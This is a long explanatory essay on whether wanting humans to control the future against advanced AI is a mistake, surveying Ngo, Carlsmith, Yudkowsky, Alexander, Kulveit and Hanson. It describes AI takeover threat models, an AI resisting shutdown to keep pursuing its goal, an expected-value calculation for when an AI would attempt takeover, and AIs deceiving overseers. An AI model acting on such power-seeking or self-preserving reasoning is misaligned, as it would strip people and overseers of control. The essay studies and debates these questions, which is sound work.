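# Is it a mistake to want to control humanity's future?

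## What controlling the future means, and three ways it could be a mistake

Writers who warn about advanced artificial intelligence often describe the worst outcome as humans losing control of the future. Most of them mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, and its more capable successors. Some critics think it is a mistake to want to keep control, though the wish can seem too obvious to need defending. They see it as a prejudice against minds unlike our own, a tyranny over whoever comes later, or an excuse for dictatorship. The dispute is older than computers, since parents, founders and governments have always wanted some say over what happens after them.

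The second-species argument is the most compact form of the warning. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) starts from the fact that human intelligence, working through complex societies and advanced technology, gives our species more control over the world than any other has. He then defends four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; their goals will be misaligned, meaning they will aim at outcomes undesirable by human standards; and developing such AIs will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future. He thinks each claim has a significant chance of coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. Ngo adds that whether AIs gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well humans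 cooperate. He was most confident that people would build the superhuman systems and least confident that the systems would have large-scale goals of their own.

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reduces the argument to two claims, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He concedes that this is "very far from airtight logic". The argument relies on comparisons. Chimpanzees would have done well to be careful about inventing humans, and people would worry if they learned that aliens were on the way, although Carlsmith points out that, unlike aliens, AGIs would be built by us.

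Both versions need a further premise, that losing control is bad. Ngo nearly states it when he writes that humanity might lose the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future. His claim about misalignment partly supports it, because agents with goals that are bad by our standards will tend to produce futures that are bad by our standards. A critic can still ask why our standards should settle the matter. Every generation so far has lost control of the future to its children, who kept some of its values and dropped others, and few people call that a catastrophe. The chimpanzees look worse off. But a chimpanzee with foresight would have had two separate complaints about humans: that they would cage chimpanzees and clear their forests, and that they would decide what the planet was for. Someone can accept the first complaint as decisive and still find the second rather presumptuous.

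The fullest treatment of these questions is Carlsmith's series of ten essays, which he began publishing in January 2024, when he worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and finished that June with *Loving a world you don't trust*. He begins by discussing gentleness towards unfamiliar minds and its risks, using the example of Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears before one killed and ate him. He then examines what he calls deep atheism, a distrust of both nature and intelligence itself, which he finds above all in Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early populariser of the danger from AI. Much of the series concerns where that distrust leads. Carlsmith uses "yang" for actively controlling things and "yin" for receiving or letting go. He fears that parts of the debate about AI push towards ever more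 control, though he ends by defending some kinds of it. He cautions that the essays are philosophy, that they deal mostly with one strand of thought, and that he does not estimate in them how likely AI is to kill people. He thinks concrete prediction ultimately matters most, and he asks readers not to mistake their opinion of Yudkowsky's philosophy for an opinion about the size of the risk.

### Four kinds of control

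People who want humanity to control its future may want any of four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

People may want to stay alive and keep what is theirs. Someone who locks her door at night has this kind of control, and she does not need an opinion about how her neighbours should live. For AI, it means systems that do not kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments.

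People may want to be able to stop or reverse a development that others have begun, just as a patient can withdraw consent to treatment without knowing much medicine or what he would like instead. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

They may want to decide who holds power. Shareholders do this when they elect a board and let it run the company. With AI, the question is which firms, governments or machines end up powerful enough to make decisions for everyone else.

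Or they may want to fix the values of later generations. A grandfather who leaves his estate on condition that his descendants keep his religion is trying to do this, usually without much success. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible, though far from certain, that advanced AI will give one generation enough power over nature to steer and stabilise the values that guide all later ones. This is usually called value lock-in.

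Staying safe and being able to call a halt are forms of protection, because they let people prevent others from killing, robbing or ruling them. Choosing who holds power and fixing later values are forms of steering, because they help decide which values shape the long-run future. Either can exist without the other. In remarks that Carlsmith discusses, Yudkowsky contrasts a corrigible AI with what he calls a Sovereign, a machine that wants exactly what humans would want if they thought everything through, so people could safely let it run the galaxies with no way to stop it. Human values would then steer everything, but no human would have a veto. People would keep a veto over a corrigible AI, though its goals might differ from theirs.

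Ordinary morality also supports protection much more strongly. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith separates two worries that writers on AI tend to combine under the phrase "wrong values". One is that AIs will kill people, take their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will gain power and direct civilisation by values that make the future worthless. People have unusually strong rights to defend themselves against killers and invaders. A woman may kill five attackers who break into her house to murder her if she has no other way to survive, but she may not run over five people on the road to reach a hospital in time to save her own life. The difference is that the attackers are aggressors. An AI that respected everyone's life and property and merely wanted a different future would not be an aggressor in this sense. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic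 waste if such an AI turned nearly all the resources within reach into something worthless, but he compares the contest over those resources to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land, which is very different from repelling an invasion.

The line between protection and steering sometimes blurs. Voters who keep a general out of office because he has promised to jail them are choosing who holds power in order to protect themselves, and a group that can block every option except one has in effect chosen that one. There is also a serious argument that protection from AI requires steering. Yudkowsky expects AIs to become so much stronger than people that people will have nothing to offer in trade and no way to defend themselves. If he is right, human safety depends on what the AIs value, so anyone who wants protection has to steer. If power stays more evenly spread, people can protect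 themselves from AIs as they now protect themselves from each other, with laws, rival powers and locks.

### Why anyone would want to steer

Wanting protection requires very little philosophy. Carlsmith says that fundamentalist Christians can object to AI killing everyone, and so can solipsists, who doubt that other people exist but would still mind dying. But wanting to steer the future usually depends on a view about morality.

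That view is moral anti-realism, which holds that no moral truth exists independently of what agents value. Most people would expect advanced aliens, if they exist, to have found the same mathematics as we have, since they would be responding to the same structure. An anti-realist expects no such agreement about ethics. In an October 2024 lecture on the series, Carlsmith used the example of a chess program, which engineers can keep making better at chess without it ever concluding that it ought to help the meek. The prediction that matters here is that clever agents need not come to agree, and he notes that some kinds of moral realism are compatible with it.

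Anti-realists can still think that values can be improved. An agent's values on reflection are what it would value after learning more and thinking its values through. Someone who cares about other people might ask whether it matters where or when those people live, and come to care about strangers and people not yet born. An agent that cared only about paperclips could reflect just as carefully on what counts as a paperclip. Both would have improved their values by their own standards, but they would be no closer to agreement.

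The second of these agents is the paperclipper, the stock example in this literature of a powerful agent with an aim worthless to us. It illustrates an intuition about how rare good outcomes are. Of all the possible arrangements of the matter in a room, a few would be good, such as those containing happy people, a few would be terrible, and nearly all the rest would be neither good nor bad. By the same reasoning, a future that nobody steers with care will probably be neither good nor bad. Carlsmith calls this a hazy intuition, not an airtight argument. Yudkowsky goes further and claims that value is fragile, so a future optimised hard for slightly wrong values would contain almost nothing of worth.

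In the usual story, the paperclipper threatens both protection and steering, since it kills everyone for their atoms and then fills the galaxies with paperclips. But an agent trying to make as much as possible of almost anything else would have the same reason to kill people, because their bodies contain useful matter. People could therefore like an AI's goal and still be killed in its pursuit. Conversely, steering would matter much less if anti-realism were false and clever minds reliably found the moral truth and acted on it, because a badly made AI would eventually correct itself, though people would still need protection until it did.

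### Factual, moral and practical mistakes

Wanting to control the future could rest on a factual mistake, as when a man barricades his house against a harmless neighbour. The economist Robin Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" the machines, treating them as a threat because they are different. Carlsmith replies that difference is sometimes a fair reason for fear, since a murderer also differs from his neighbours, and that everything depends on whether this particular difference is dangerous. A factual objection could be that AIs would be no more likely than future humans to kill or rob, which concerns protection, or that their values would be no further from ours than those of our remote descendants, which concerns steering. Showing one would not show the other; for example, a law-abiding AI might still want a future that we would find empty.

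Someone can also be right about the danger and wrong to want control. The novelist and Christian apologist C.S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* that a generation would be a tyrant over its successors if it could decide their values and no longer believed in an objective morality that binds both them and itself. His objection is that control wrongs other people. Another moral objection is to the person who wants it. Most people would be alarmed by a man who wanted to be dictator of the universe, even if he had no chance of succeeding and had harmed nobody. Carlsmith thinks this reaction deserves attention before anyone has worked out exactly what justifies it. Protection is much less open to either objection. Few people think it tyrannical to lock a door, although a frightened householder can wrong an innocent caller.

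Third, pursuing control could bring about what it was meant to prevent. In an essay that Carlsmith examines, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that a central authority that coordinates everything could turn out to be someone like Stalin, but that without one people stay stuck in competitions that ruin everyone. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a person sets out to fix a partner or a government tries to plan an economy. The damage can also come without a tyrant. Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligent AI is the raw power it would confer, whether or not any system escapes human control, and that much well-meant work on alignment, the effort to give AIs the intended goals, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. This is an objection to the means, and a person can accept it and still want humans to stay in charge.

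These objections need different kinds of evidence. The risk that someone could use fear of AI to excuse a seizure of power is a reason to be careful about how we respond to a threat, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. People often infer from this risk that AI is not dangerous. Carlsmith rejects that inference because a true claim can justify frightening acts.

### Accepting power and seeking it

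Alexander also writes that he wants to rule the universe, but he qualifies this by saying that he would not object if someone offered him the job, that he does not expect the offer, and that he would be content for humans, or something that respects humans, to have it. Plenty of people who would never plot to seize power might say the same. The usual argument that almost any capable agent wants power relies on this weaker attitude, a willingness to accept power. Power helps with nearly every goal, so an agent that could have it without giving anything up would generally take it.

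Carlsmith argues that accepting power that requires no effort or wrongdoing is so different from actively trying to become a dictator that "wanting" seems an odd word for it. How hard an agent will try to get power depends on what it stands to gain and what it refuses to do. An agent that is easily satisfied, or whose goals end next week, gains little from ruling the universe. The moral and practical objections are strongest against actively seeking power, which usually means taking something from other people. They still have some force when someone offers power as a gift, since it can corrupt whoever accepts it, and people are poor judges of their own fitness to rule. Someone who seeks power also can't count on learning afterwards that seizing it was justified. If he takes over the world partly to gain the wisdom to judge whether he should have, he may discover too late that he should not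 have.

People who build AI cannot wait for the offer, because they are already shaping what their systems will value. Carlsmith sees no natural default that they could respectfully leave alone. A company that trains a system for profit, with no thought to its values, still shapes how the system behaves.

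## The case for taking control

People who want to steer the future usually start by denying that anything else is looking after it. Yudkowsky often illustrates this with animals that eat their young. Some biologists once expected predators to evolve to breed less to avoid running out of prey. Yudkowsky ridicules them, and he reports that when the biologist Michael Wade selected for small groups of beetles, the adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae. Carlsmith looked at the paper Yudkowsky cites and did not see that result in it. Other examples include the larvae of some wasps, which eat their way out of living caterpillars, and old elephants, which starve when their last set of teeth falls out.

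Yudkowsky thinks the universe has no aims, so he doesn't consider nature cruel. When his brother died at nineteen, he wrote that he would call the death evil if any mind had caused or permitted it, but that he did not believe the universe to be evil. Carlsmith calls mere disbelief in a good God "shallow atheism". Deep atheism also means not trusting traditions, institutions, evolution or intelligence to produce good outcomes. If that distrust is right, good outcomes have to come from agents who care about them and have the power to act.

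How much this proves depends on how hard it is to get a good outcome by accident. Carlsmith compares it to shaking a box of sand, which is unlikely to produce a sandcastle but will probably satisfy someone who only wants nobody to suffer. The argument therefore needs a demanding standard for a good outcome. Even then, we can infer little from the rarity of good outcomes until we know what process selects among the possible ones. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research group Forethought, gives the example of aircraft, which are common because engineers aimed at flight, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly. Wings also evolved several times without anyone aiming at them, because flying helped animals survive. So a future that nobody steers could still go well if some process reliably pushed it towards good things. Intelligence and competition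 are the obvious candidates, and the case for taking control is largely a case against relying on either.

Some of the disagreement may be temperamental. Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, suggests that tragedies and encounters with nature's brutality can change a person's stance towards the universe, often through instinct more than scientific belief. He also explores "optimistic cosmism", which gives weight to things about the universe that nobody would have predicted. Neither temperament settles what to trust, which Carlsmith thinks is mostly a question of evidence. He borrows the writer Kaj Sotala's point that vigilance takes resources, so the bare possibility of danger can't justify it.

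### Why intelligence might not help

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Carlsmith explains mechanically why someone might believe it. Suppose part of a mind recognises certain states of the world and is connected to the mind's behaviour, so that the mind acts to bring those states about. An engineer could connect any recognisable state in the same way, whether a happy child or a bent piece of wire. Making the mind better at predicting and planning would improve its methods without changing which states it pursues.

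According to Carlsmith, moral realists have three replies, and only the second offers much reassurance. Some realists hold that moral truth lies entirely outside nature and has no effect on it. He thinks we would then have no more reason to trust human intuitions about morality than a paperclipper's. Others hold that reason gives access to moral truth. They should predict that aliens and AIs will come to agree with us about morality, and that a paperclipper that took up moral philosophy would eventually change its behavior. The rest think that AIs would know the moral truth but might not care, like people who accept that they ought to give more to charity and don't. For anyone deciding whether to trust an AI, this third view has much the same implications as Yudkowsky's.

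Carlsmith shares Yudkowsky's scepticism about moral realism and finds at least some kinds of deep atheism quite plausible. He has since become less sure that the picture behind the orthogonality thesis is right. Answering questions after his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, he said he was trying to work out whether an agent's goals and its skill at pursuing them are as separate as the thesis assumes, though he added that anyone who denies this needs a workable alternative. The thesis also covers only which minds are possible, not which ones companies will build, and it is no reason for fear if developers know how to give an AI good goals.

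### Why most goals make power useful

If an AI has goals we dislike, it matters a great deal whether it will fight us for them. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way, such as resources, freedom to act and their own continued existence. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. It would also be slightly more likely to succeed if nobody could interfere with it at all.

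The argument concerns agents that pursue goals. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists the reasons people give for expecting AIs to be such agents. Goal-directed systems are useful, so companies have an economic reason to build them. Training may also produce them unintentionally. Finally, "coherence arguments" suggest that a system with some goal-directedness will tend to acquire more. Grace sets out this case to identify its weaknesses.

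The argument weakens once an agent has something to lose. Suppose an AI values control of the world at 1, a failed attempt to get it at 0, and a peaceful life under existing laws at some number *b* in between. If it has no scruples, it does better by trying whenever its chance of success is above *b*. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gets very little from a peaceful life compared with what it could make from a galaxy, so its *b* is close to 0 and even a poor chance is worth taking. An AI that is nearly satisfied with a modest income might have a *b* of 0.95. In Yudkowsky's picture, though, AIs are so far ahead of humans that the chance of success is nearly 1, and even the easily satisfied AI would try unless something in its values ruled it out.

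Carlsmith regards the claim that AIs will converge so strongly on dangerous kinds of power-seeking as one of the weaker parts of the case, and he calls the possibility that it is false a key source of hope. He still thinks the risk is disturbingly large. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that where power is spread out and developers have given an AI some inhibitions, its choice about whether to seek power becomes much more complicated. The choice depends on what the AI would gain, how likely it is to succeed and how good its alternative is. Developers and governments can affect all of these, even if they never give an AI exactly the values they wanted.

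### Fragile value

So far the argument has dealt with AIs whose goals are plainly bad. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that even roughly human goals would not be enough to produce a roughly good future. He thinks the goals that shape the future must inherit human morality in detail, including the standards by which people revise it.

Yudkowsky imagines an opponent who accuses him of bigotry and is happy to let the galaxy fill with creatures nothing like us. He replies that he would be happy with that too. If things go right, he expects a civilisation of strange beings with experiences and projects he could never understand. He thinks the future will be dull if it doesn't inherit human values.

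Each of his examples removes one thing. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Another mind might care about the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not about whether the discovery or the friend was real, and so live in a permanent illusion. In the last example, a mind makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so there is nobody to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

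Yudkowsky thinks the human wish for a steady supply of novelty for its own sake was an accident of evolution. People often object that boredom must be useful, so any successful mind would have it. He answers that exploration, not boredom, is useful, and only up to a point. Most agents trying to maximise something would explore for as long as it helped, then repeat the best option they had found.

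He claims that more than one kind of error would be fatal, not that every small error would be. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he would put first. He writes that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the expected value of the future. But he adds that humans might even want to be friends with aliens who had independently evolved just these three, which leaves room for a lot of variation in other qualities.

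Yudkowsky also argues that his cosmopolitan critics are still relying on their own values. The preference for a diverse and surprising universe over one full of paperclips exists in human brains but not in every possible mind. If nobody with that preference has any influence, nothing is left to bring such a universe about. This is a good reply to someone who says that any future is as good as any other, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks other kinds of mind would share enough of the preference.

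### When does a small error ruin everything?

The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found is "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. The extremal version is about pursuing the target with enormous power. Two standards may agree closely on the options people ordinarily face, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger set, where the two standards may be nearly unrelated. If so, the best option by the slightly wrong standard is about as good, by the right one, as an option picked at random.

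A small example shows when this happens. An AI has 100 units of resources to divide between joy, *x*, and understanding, *y*. The true value of the result is √(xy), so each good is worthless without the other and the best split is 50:50, but the AI may have a slightly different goal.

| What the AI maximises | Splits it can choose | Split it picks | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(xy), the true value | any | 50:50 | 50 |
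| x + 0.9y | 40:60 to 60:40 | 60:40 | 49 |
| x + 0.9y | any | 100:0 | 0 |
| x^0.6 · y^0.4 | any | 60:40 | 49 |
| x^0.9 · y^0.1 | any | 90:10 | 30 |

The goal x + 0.9y looks sound as long as the choice stays between 40:60 and 60:40, where every split has a true value of 49 to 50. Without those limits, the AI puts everything into joy, because each unit it moves there raises its score by 0.1, and the true value falls to zero. Choosing at random would give about 39 on average. The goal x^0.6 · y^0.4 favours joy even more strongly, but without limits it still keeps 98 per cent of the best possible value.

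The two goals are wrong in different ways. The goal x + 0.9y includes both joy and understanding but leaves out the fact that neither can replace the other. The goal x^0.6 · y^0.4 accounts for that but has the wrong weights. Badly wrong weights still do damage, as the last row shows, but the damage grows gradually. It also matters how joy and understanding combine in the true value. If the true value were x + y, joy could fully make up for missing understanding, and spending everything on joy would lose no value.

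Grace has objected, and Carlsmith repeats the objection, that Yudkowsky's examples are of minds that lack something essential, such as boredom, contact with reality or consciousness. Leaving out one of these can be disastrous, but an AI could differ from us in countless smaller ways, and a mind that gets bored slightly less easily than we do would not ruin the future. Yudkowsky does sometimes seem to claim that small differences matter greatly too, as when he writes that if you start mutating an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI produces from it falls off rapidly. Carlsmith thinks his side has to say much more about when and why two similar standards diverge. He also points out that extremal Goodhart isn't restricted to machines, so it might apply between one human and another.

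The table also suggests a remedy that doesn't require perfect values. The flawed goal x + 0.9y did almost no harm while something kept the AI within limits. People who believe that value is fragile usually conclude that they must get the AI's values exactly right, but they could equally conclude that nobody should be able to rearrange everything at will. The second conclusion calls mainly for protection rather than steering, though keeping a very powerful agent within limits might be as hard as getting its values right.

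### The case for expecting takeover

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human will die, and they want governments to stop it by treaty. They argue that because engineers make AI by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the system behaves as they want, rather than by writing down its goals, it can end up with preferences that nobody chose. They compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who like sweet things and invented sweeteners with no food value. In their view, a superintelligence with equally odd preferences could satisfy them better with the planet's matter and energy, and humans would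 be in its way. They are sure it would win without claiming to know how, just as someone can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict the moves.

This version depends less on tiny errors than the 2009 essay did. According to Carlsmith, Soares expects the first AI minds to be a tangle of badly fitting parts with no clearly separate goal, and expects what such a mind ends up wanting to depend on how it resolves its own conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions correct a mind's false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a bad goal that happened to produce good behaviour in every test.

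Carlsmith answers that much of this is true of people too. Humans also have conflicting motives, and how they reflect on them depends on accidents of upbringing. If that doesn't lead most people to want something worthless, we need to know why it would lead AIs to. Another reply is that developers, unlike evolution, can test each AI and retrain it, much as dog breeders can reject an aggressive animal in each generation. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this works only while the AI is too weak to take over. Once it is strong enough, it is in a situation no test has reproduced, and if it then behaves differently, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake. That is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but it does not show that the system will behave differently.

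### Competition as a second route

The future could also go wrong without a superintelligence seizing power. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known essay on this possibility. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Alexander uses the name for competition that forces everyone to give up what they care about.

One of his illustrations is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out all their profits. Filters that cost $300 a month solve the problem, and if every farmer runs one, they each earn $700. Then one farmer switches his filter off. He earns $999 and the others earn $699. If enough of the others copy him, they all end up poorer than when everyone filtered, even though nobody wanted this result and none of the farmers is especially wicked.

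Alexander thinks the same pressure exists wherever people compete for power. Anyone who sacrifices something good for an advantage is more likely to win, so art, leisure and kindness survive only while competition is weak enough to allow them. His remedy is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. Alexander calls it a Gardener over the entire universe, who would optimise for human values, and he thinks nothing else will stop competition from eroding those values. Earlier in the essay he had called the choice between risking a Stalin and leaving competition alone "a really hard problem". Carlsmith thinks that by the end Alexander is nonetheless willing to risk Stalin to a substantial degree.

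The fish farmers don't need a Gardener, though. They all prefer the world with filters, so an enforceable contract or a local inspector would be enough. Carlsmith's 2025 talk builds on this point and criticizes *Meditations on Moloch* for not distinguishing adequately between two kinds of competition. In the first kind, such as the lake or an arms race that both sides would rather avoid, everyone loses, so everyone has a reason to coordinate. He is optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier. The second kind is harder to deal with because good values lose to bad ones and the winners are happy with the result.

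### Losing influence without a takeover

Competition could take control away from humans well before anyone colonises a galaxy. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Ngo described an early version of this argument, which he credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In this version, firms and countries that slow down to align their AIs lose to those that don't. As the systems become more capable, their decisions become too complex for people to understand or correct, and AIs that don't prioritise human values end up controlling most of the resources of the far future.

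*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops the idea without assuming that any AI plots against anyone. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people can vote, buy and complain, and partly because these institutions need people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work more cheaply, the need disappears, and so does much of the reason to treat people well. Some states that live on oil revenue already show how this can happen, since they can more easily ignore citizens whose taxes they don't depend on. The effects could also reinforce each other, because companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to change laws and public opinion. Kulveit and his colleagues think humans could eventually lose their influence permanently.

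Carlsmith agrees that human labour will not be able to compete with AI in the long run, and he puts little hope in everyone insisting on human priests and poets. But he distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a security guard to protect her children, the guard does the work, but the work serves what she cares about. Similarly, people might own AIs that defend them and earn money for them to spend as they like. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and problematic in many ways, but it shows that people could keep some power even if their labour were no longer useful.

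Optimists can add that people with honest and very capable AI advisers would presumably notice that they were losing influence and could act before it was too late. However, property and voting rights protect people only while institutions uphold them, and those institutions would no longer need most people. It therefore matters who owns the AIs and commands the police while humans still have bargaining power. Settling this would be a limited kind of steering, since people would be choosing who holds power without deciding what later generations should value.

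### Competitors who only want to grow

In his talk, Carlsmith asks whether good values could still lose even if people solved all these problems, so that AIs reliably served human values and nobody wasted resources on conflicts that everyone regrets. The optimistic view rests on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. On this assumption, someone who wants a happy universe can gather resources exactly as a paperclipper would, and needs to differ only in how they finally use them. Good values would then have no built-in disadvantage.

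Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. Some agents, which he calls locusts, might simply want to grow and consume as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to arrive at the next one 1 per cent sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy, even for paperclips, would not do that. It would also agree to a truce in which nobody burned galaxies, but the locust has no reason to, because it likes burning them. Good agents may have other handicaps. They may refuse to lie or steal, have to protect frail human bodies, and stop to think when a more reckless rival wouldn't.

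Carlsmith's audience and readers raised several objections. One person pointed out that competition often rewards goodness, as when businesses succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve the wants of whoever has money, and in a world of unconscious staple-makers they would efficiently supply staples. Another suggested that failures of strategy-stealing might handicap bad agents as often as good ones, and Carlsmith conceded that he had been free to choose the opponent that suited his argument. A commenter on the published transcript guessed that whoever reached resources in space first would have an 80 per cent chance of being able to defend them with little effort, so ignoring locusts would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. That still seems a lot to lose, and the same discussion includes reasons the guess could be wrong, such as that enormous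 structures in space make easy targets.

A world of locusts might also be less bleak than it sounds. They would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too, and they might vary as much as the species in an ecosystem. Carlsmith treats all this as open. He thinks it is plausible enough that unlimited competition would be terrible, so we should not simply let it happen. He also thinks the best futures would require someone to prevent or constrain at least locust-like values.

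Carlsmith is uneasy about what taking control could involve, including limits on growth, on colonising space or on which minds anyone may create. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. The limits might also fall into bad hands or lead to stagnation. When one questioner said this sounded like liberal democracies putting targeted limits on capitalism, Carlsmith replied that his first answer was not very different. Another suggested allowing any mix of values as long as there were no locusts. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if the dangerous values really formed such a narrow range. But he thinks selection constantly pushes agents towards valuing power and growth for their own sake. A ban would therefore have to deal with ordinary firms and governments as they drifted that way, and whoever enforced it would need a great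 deal of power for a very long time.

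## The case for letting go: Hanson and the defenders of AI successors

Anyone who wanted to keep unwelcome values out of the future would have to keep doing so for as long as people kept changing. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks this would be a disaster. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases Hanson's argument from a debate. Once colonists leave for another star, nobody can decide for all of civilisation which changes to allow. People who want to keep that power must therefore stay in the solar system, where Hanson expects them to decline slowly. He would rather they expanded, even though their descendants would be very weird by our standards.

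That objection is about what we would give up to control the future. Hanson also thinks that people who would accept that loss to stop AI are inconsistent, because they seem untroubled by how much their human descendants will change.

### The charge of partiality

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an article for the online magazine Quillette, Hanson says people engage in othering when they expect a conflict. They present a united front and refuse to trade or negotiate with outsiders the way they do with each other. He thinks the last few centuries have shown that people usually do better by drawing their enemies into trade. Hanson adds, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that "hate" and "intolerance" are not overly strong words for the common attitude to AI.

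Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and take property, and more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless.
2. AIs are in fact no more likely than future humans to do or be any of these things.
3. The greater fear of AIs is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

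He thinks the dispute is mostly about the claim that AIs are no more dangerous than future humans. Hanson can defend it by showing either that AIs will be more like us than the worriers suppose, or that future humans will be less like us. Even if he succeeds, the charge of prejudice doesn't quite follow, because someone who studies the evidence and overestimates the danger isn't necessarily bigoted.

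Carlsmith also doubts that the worriers have the vice Hanson describes. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him generally care about the welfare of conscious machines and don't mind that the machines are silicon. They fear what AIs might do, as anyone would fear a murderer who gained power. Carlsmith adds, though, that people have a long history of mistaking harmless strangers for murderers. We usually condemn racists for overlooking something people share, such as their humanity or their capacity to suffer, rather than for failing to respect all differences. Anyone who thinks it is fine to own a laptop but wrong to own a slave is treating a difference between the two as morally important.

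A charge of prejudice can also be about the motives of people who fear AI, whatever the facts about AI itself. In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, an essay for the magazine Noema, the biologist Michael Levin attributes much of the hostility to insecurity about what makes humans real and important. He thinks setting humans against machines encourages people to love only their own kind. He may be right about many people's motives, but we can learn little from those motives about whether AI is safe.

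### Are AIs our descendants?

Hanson's boldest reply is that AIs aren't outsiders. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), also for Quillette, he calls them "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" broadly, to mean whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but he thinks that for at least the last ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture. People want AIs that can share their world, so they are giving them human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law. AIs will pass on these tendencies when they help to build better AIs. Hanson concludes that anyone who instinctively wants to fight AIs for being strange is making an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones.

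Hanson compares fear of AI to wanting to stop people leaving Earth because space is so much bigger that its inhabitants would eventually dominate, and might kill everyone who stayed behind. He thinks this fear is confused, because no space people exist yet, and when they do they will be descendants of people on Earth today, as will the people then living on Earth. He accepts that once both groups exist it might make sense to take a side.

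This concession matters because many people who fear AI expect to live alongside it. Hanson is answering people who prefer one kind of heir to another, but someone with no such preference can still object to being killed by an heir. The appeal to evolution is weaker still. Even by evolution's standards, Hanson's wide definition of "descendant" is doubtful. If animals adopted infants at random from the whole population and raised them devotedly, they would have plenty of heirs, but selection wouldn't favour the habit. And people who use contraception already ignore what selection favours, usually without thinking they have made a mistake.

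The useful part of the argument is that if AIs carry on things people love, we have reason to be glad of them, whatever they are made of. Whether they will do so depends partly on how companies train them and partly on what happens to them afterwards.

### Would the law hold them?

Hanson expects AI to arrive through something like ordinary lawful capitalism. In his view, many organisations will supply competing AIs, and law and competition will push them to make their products civil. The makers and their customers would roughly choose the AIs' values, and they would bear most of the harm from mistakes, so they would have good reason to keep testing. The worst failures he expects resemble military coups, or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which rarely threaten the rest of the world. Where failures could hurt outsiders, he would extend legal liability and perhaps require firms to carry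 insurance.

Hanson also considers the possibility of a violent revolution. Any coalition that believes it has more force than everyone else, even temporarily, might take other people's property and kill them or leave them to starve. Working adults could do this to retirees now. Hanson thinks they refrain less out of kindness than because they fear punishment and disapproval. They should also fear that a first revolution would make a second one easier, with themselves as the victims. AIs would have the same reasons to refrain, so his argument doesn't depend on their being especially good.

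Hanson also thinks fear of an AI revolt could cause one. AIs are easy to copy, so competition would push their wages down almost to what it costs to run them. Keeping an AI as a slave would then earn its owner very little, so freeing it would cost very little. People who were too afraid to free their AIs would risk a rebellion for almost no gain.

Carlsmith finds much of this under-argued. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the claim that AIs will have human-like values. A person can fit into an office while deceiving colleagues. Hanson allows that AIs might behave oddly in unusual situations or deceive people when they could get away with it, but he says the same of humans, which is why employers monitor them. Readers discussing Hanson's article on the forum LessWrong also disagreed about whether developers choose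 AIs' values even roughly. One agreed with Yudkowsky that current methods come nowhere near doing so. Another replied that GPT-4 behaved far better than the raw model had before training on human feedback, and thought it unlikely that this was all deception.

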